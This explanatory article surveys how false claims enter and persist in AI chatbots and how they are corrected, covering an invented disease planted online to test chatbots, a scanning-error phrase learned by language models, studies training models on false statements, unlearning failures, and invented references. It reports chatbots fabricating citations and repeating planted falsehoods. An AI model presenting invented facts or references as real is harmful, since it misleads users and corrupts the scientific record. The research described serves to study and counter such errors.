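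Rewriting a false claim is usually better than deleting the page, because copies may survive and nothing would then contradict them. The denial should be in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Claude Shannon never wrote this paper," which makes it harder for software to repeat the claim without the denial. Griffin's disclaimer was separate from the false quotations about Shannon, so software could extract the quotations alone.

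The last step takes more attempts than people might expect. If a chatbot gives the false answer a share p of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If an error appears in 10% of answers, five attempts have only a 41% chance of revealing it, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, after n correct answers in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n.

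The attempts should be spread over time because chatbots change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current, and a few clearly gave inconsistent answers.

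### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase from a scanning error to several commercial language models.

The earliest sources researchers found for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" were two papers from the 1950s in the journal Bacteriological Reviews. When someone digitised the papers, the software joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in another. The phrase later appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, published in 2017 and 2019. The intended term was probably "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

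The phrase therefore seems to have two separate origins. Finding the same strange error on two pages is usually good evidence of copying, but here it would have been misleading.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, and its use had grown in the 2020s. The researchers tested whether language models had learned it by giving them extracts from the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while two earlier models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained it.

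This comparison helped the researchers work out roughly when the error arrived, as Witzenberger told Freethink in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. Snoswell and colleagues think the error most likely entered through Common Crawl, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on it, but GPT-2 and BERT were not trained on it.

The evidence is good but indirect. GPT-3 is also over a hundred times as large as GPT-2, so the phrase might have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 retaining it. The test also cannot show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from the old scans or the Iranian papers, or how many later authors got it from a chatbot rather than another paper.

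Correcting the published papers was slow. Springer Nature retracted one, though the retraction was contested. Elsevier, another publisher, tried to justify the phrase and later issued a correction. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that looks for signs of unreliable research, now flags the phrase.

Cleaning the training data is difficult because a filter that drops every page with the phrase would also drop the pages explaining that it is nonsense, including the researchers' own article. A developer could remove only the papers that use the phrase seriously, but someone would first have to tell those papers apart from the explanations. This is feasible for one known phrase, but not for errors that nobody has noticed.

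Snoswell and colleagues found that the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. Publicity about the error has produced many pages explaining it, which newer models can learn from. To check whether those pages corrected the error, a tester would need to ask a model what the phrase means and also have it continue a methods section from a scientific paper, because a model could explain the error correctly and still write the phrase.

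### Bixonimania

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania. Blue light from screens supposedly causes its symptoms, which are sore eyes and darkened eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system". An invented word suits this purpose because almost any page that contains it must lead back to her team. A wrong date for a battle would be much harder to trace, since several people can make the same mistake independently.

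The team published blog posts in March 2024, followed by two preprints, which were not peer reviewed, on 26 April and 6 May. The preprints contained obvious jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, and some of the funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. At least one preprint stated that it was entirely made up. A doctor might also have noticed that the condition's name included "mania", a psychiatric term.

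In April 2024, only weeks after the first blog post about bixonimania, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributed it to blue light. The short gap suggests that the chatbots retrieved the claim from the web rather than learned it in training. Some chatbots also mentioned the disease when users asked only about discoloured eyelids. This is more worrying because people with real symptoms ask such questions.

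Researchers also passed the error on by citing one of the preprints in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal, probably because they had not read it. A search tool could treat their article as independent support from a better source, although it contained no new evidence for the disease.

Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, Nature reported on the experiment on 7 April, and the preprint server took down both papers that month. Several AI systems then began to give correct answers. It is impossible to tell which of these events helped most, but the publicity probably mattered more than the removal of the false preprints, because it filled the data void with pages describing the disease as invented. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article, which describes it as a fake disease.

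Few errors get this much attention. Someone who finds a false claim about a small company or a minor drug usually has to write the correction themselves and wait for search engines to index it.

### Do fact checks change the answers?

Full Fact's test, described earlier, suggests that a published fact check often helps. Its lists contain 33 errors from before the fact checks appeared and only six from afterwards, although some entries cover several chatbots. Five of the six were old errors that persisted, and the other was Grok's new error about the mayor of New York.

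Some of this improvement could come from chance, or from other outlets that debunked the same claims in the meantime. To separate these effects, Full Fact would need to ask twice about some claims that nobody fact-checked in between.

Chatbots that search the web can use a fact check soon after it is published. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots' failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. This may be because June had more breaking news, so false stories spread before chatbots could find fact checks. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center found that models cited PolitiFact more than any other source, but all the claims in its test came from PolitiFact. Retrieving a fact check does not guarantee a good answer. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviewed a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language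 fact-checker, and found a mixed record.

Fact checks may also work through training. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes a test in which four leading models gave 2,268 answers about 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. They repeated the fabrication outright in 3% of all answers and left it unclear whether the claim was true in another 16%. Fact checks seemed to turn many of these unclear answers into clear rejections.

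The overall rejection rate was 81%, which implies that only about 19 of the 63 fabrications had a fact check. Fact-checkers also tend to pick prominent stories, and newspapers debunk those too. But when a fact check had appeared in time for training, the models repeated its particular vocabulary, which the story's prominence alone would not explain.

This finding supports the earlier suggestion that training on fact checks works differently from training on false documents with a warning on top. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this difference by training models on false claims paired with corrections.

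### Retracted papers

A retraction should work like a fact check, but it is easier for a system to miss. The journal puts a notice on its page, but copies in other archives may not include it. A model trained before the retraction has only the original paper in its training data.

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini by asking it to assess 217 retracted or otherwise discredited papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When asked whether specific claims from retracted papers were true, the model responded positively about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small and now old model, so newer ones may do better, especially with web search.

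A retrieval system can check whether a paper has been retracted before using it. Most papers have a unique identifier, which the system can look up in a database of retractions. This check is simple and, unlike a check for satire or AI-generated text, requires no judgement about style. It misses papers that should be retracted but haven't been, and news articles that repeated a paper's claims before the retraction.

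### Changing the model

If the error is in the model, the developer can train it further on correct statements or try to edit the fact directly. ROME, an editing method from 2022, identifies a layer that seems to store a fact and changes some of its weights. For example, it can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2024) found that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts. The edited model might say the tower is in Rome but still recommend a hotel in Paris for visiting it.

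Another approach, unlearning, tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, but the removal can be superficial. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. This rose to 83% when the researchers rounded the weights to lower precision, a common way to save memory. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding reversed much of its effect.

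Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show why asking a model about the fact is not enough to test a repair. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then had them play a guessing game. Each round used eight cards with city names. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers, so a different choice had to come from different answers.

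After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct questions. But the false card won only 3% to 21% of the games, 2 to 14 percentage points more than after the same amount of training on true statements. So in this test, direct questions greatly overstated the effect on decisions.

They could also miss an effect. After 500 false statements per country, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. These seemingly unaffected cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model's choice switched from the true card to the false one, and 12 of 18 such games for the other model. Tian and Rizoiu also found that further training on true statements restored the correct answers, but not the decisions that depended on them.

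Real misinformation usually contains more than one wrong fact. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the misleading posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Arson arrests were stated as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text.

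The model often repeated this story even after it stopped giving the figure of 183. In another version, the researchers corrected the figure to 24 in the training text but kept the misleading wording about arrests, and the model still repeated the arrest story. The results varied a lot between training runs, from two to eight of 12 answers, but they suggest that correcting a number can leave the more damaging part of a false claim in place.

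Testing a repair therefore requires at least three kinds of task: a direct question, a related question and a piece of work that uses the fact. For the bushfires, a tester could ask how many people police charged with arson, ask what caused the fires, and request a briefing for a local council. The models in this study had between half a billion and 48 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

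### Invented references

Keeping an error out of the record takes less work than tracing it afterwards. Scientific references are a good place to start, because software can check whether a paper exists.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, cleaned up the titles they could not match, and then tried Google Scholar. Some real references always remain unmatched, for example because of a garbled title, so they counted only the increase in the rate of unmatched references over the rate before language models came into wide use.

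By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, were invented. The estimates were 0.39% for the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law papers. If the trend continued through December, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references that year. Most affected papers contained only a few, so rejecting the worst papers would not solve the problem.

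Existing checks caught few of the invented references. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85% of the invented references were still there.

These references can start to look real, even to someone checking them. Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a work because other papers cite it, even if nobody can find the work, and the number of such entries is rising. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so they would have counted a widely copied fake as real. This is one reason their estimate is probably too low.

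However, copying does not seem to be the main source of invented references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models 69 passages from published papers, each with one reference removed. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was fake. The models rarely reproduced these fake references, and the ones they made up were generally different. Deleting existing fake references would therefore do little to stop models from inventing new ones.

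Without web search, the 26 models invented 55% of the references they were asked for. The rate was 35% among the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and it invented 21% of the references it did give. When models named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the list of authors was right only 52% of the time. Typically, the model got the first author right and invented the others.

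A writing tool can prevent most of these errors by copying the whole record from a database instead of letting the model fill it in. Journals can check references on submission, but an editor still has to look at the results. Suppose 0.3% of references are invented, and the software flags all of them but also flags 1.5% of the real ones because it fails to match them. Only about one in six flagged references would be invented. The check also doesn't detect real papers that fail to support the sentence citing them, which Zhao and colleagues consider a more common and more difficult problem.

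### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia matters for prevention because AI systems train on it and often cite it. In August 2025, the English edition began letting administrators delete some AI-generated pages without the usual discussion. The rule covers pages with clear signs that no person reviewed them, such as references to nonexistent works or a chatbot's remarks to its user. It avoids much of the uncertainty of AI detectors because a reader can check these signs directly. However, it does not cover a fluent page whose references are real but do not support the text.

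In March 2026, the English edition went further and banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copyediting and translation. Volunteers still have to recognise machine-written text, so the ban probably works best against people who are careless or who obey the rules. Each language edition makes its own rules, so the ban does not cover the small editions described earlier.

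### Who answers for a false summary

Someone harmed by a false answer can ask the developer to correct it, but courts have disagreed about whether the developer is liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors. The journalist had also quickly found that the claim was false, and never published it.

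A Hamburg court took a stricter view in September 2025, after Grok's account on X had falsely claimed that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement and issued a preliminary order against repeating it. One difference is that Grok had posted the claim publicly, while ChatGPT had answered a single user, who doubted the answer.

AI search summaries fall in between, since each user sees an answer privately but many may see the same one. In the same month, a Frankfurt court considered a complaint by a doctors' association about an AI Overview on penis enlargement surgery. The court refused to issue an order against Google because it did not find the summary false when read as a whole, but accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle breach competition law.
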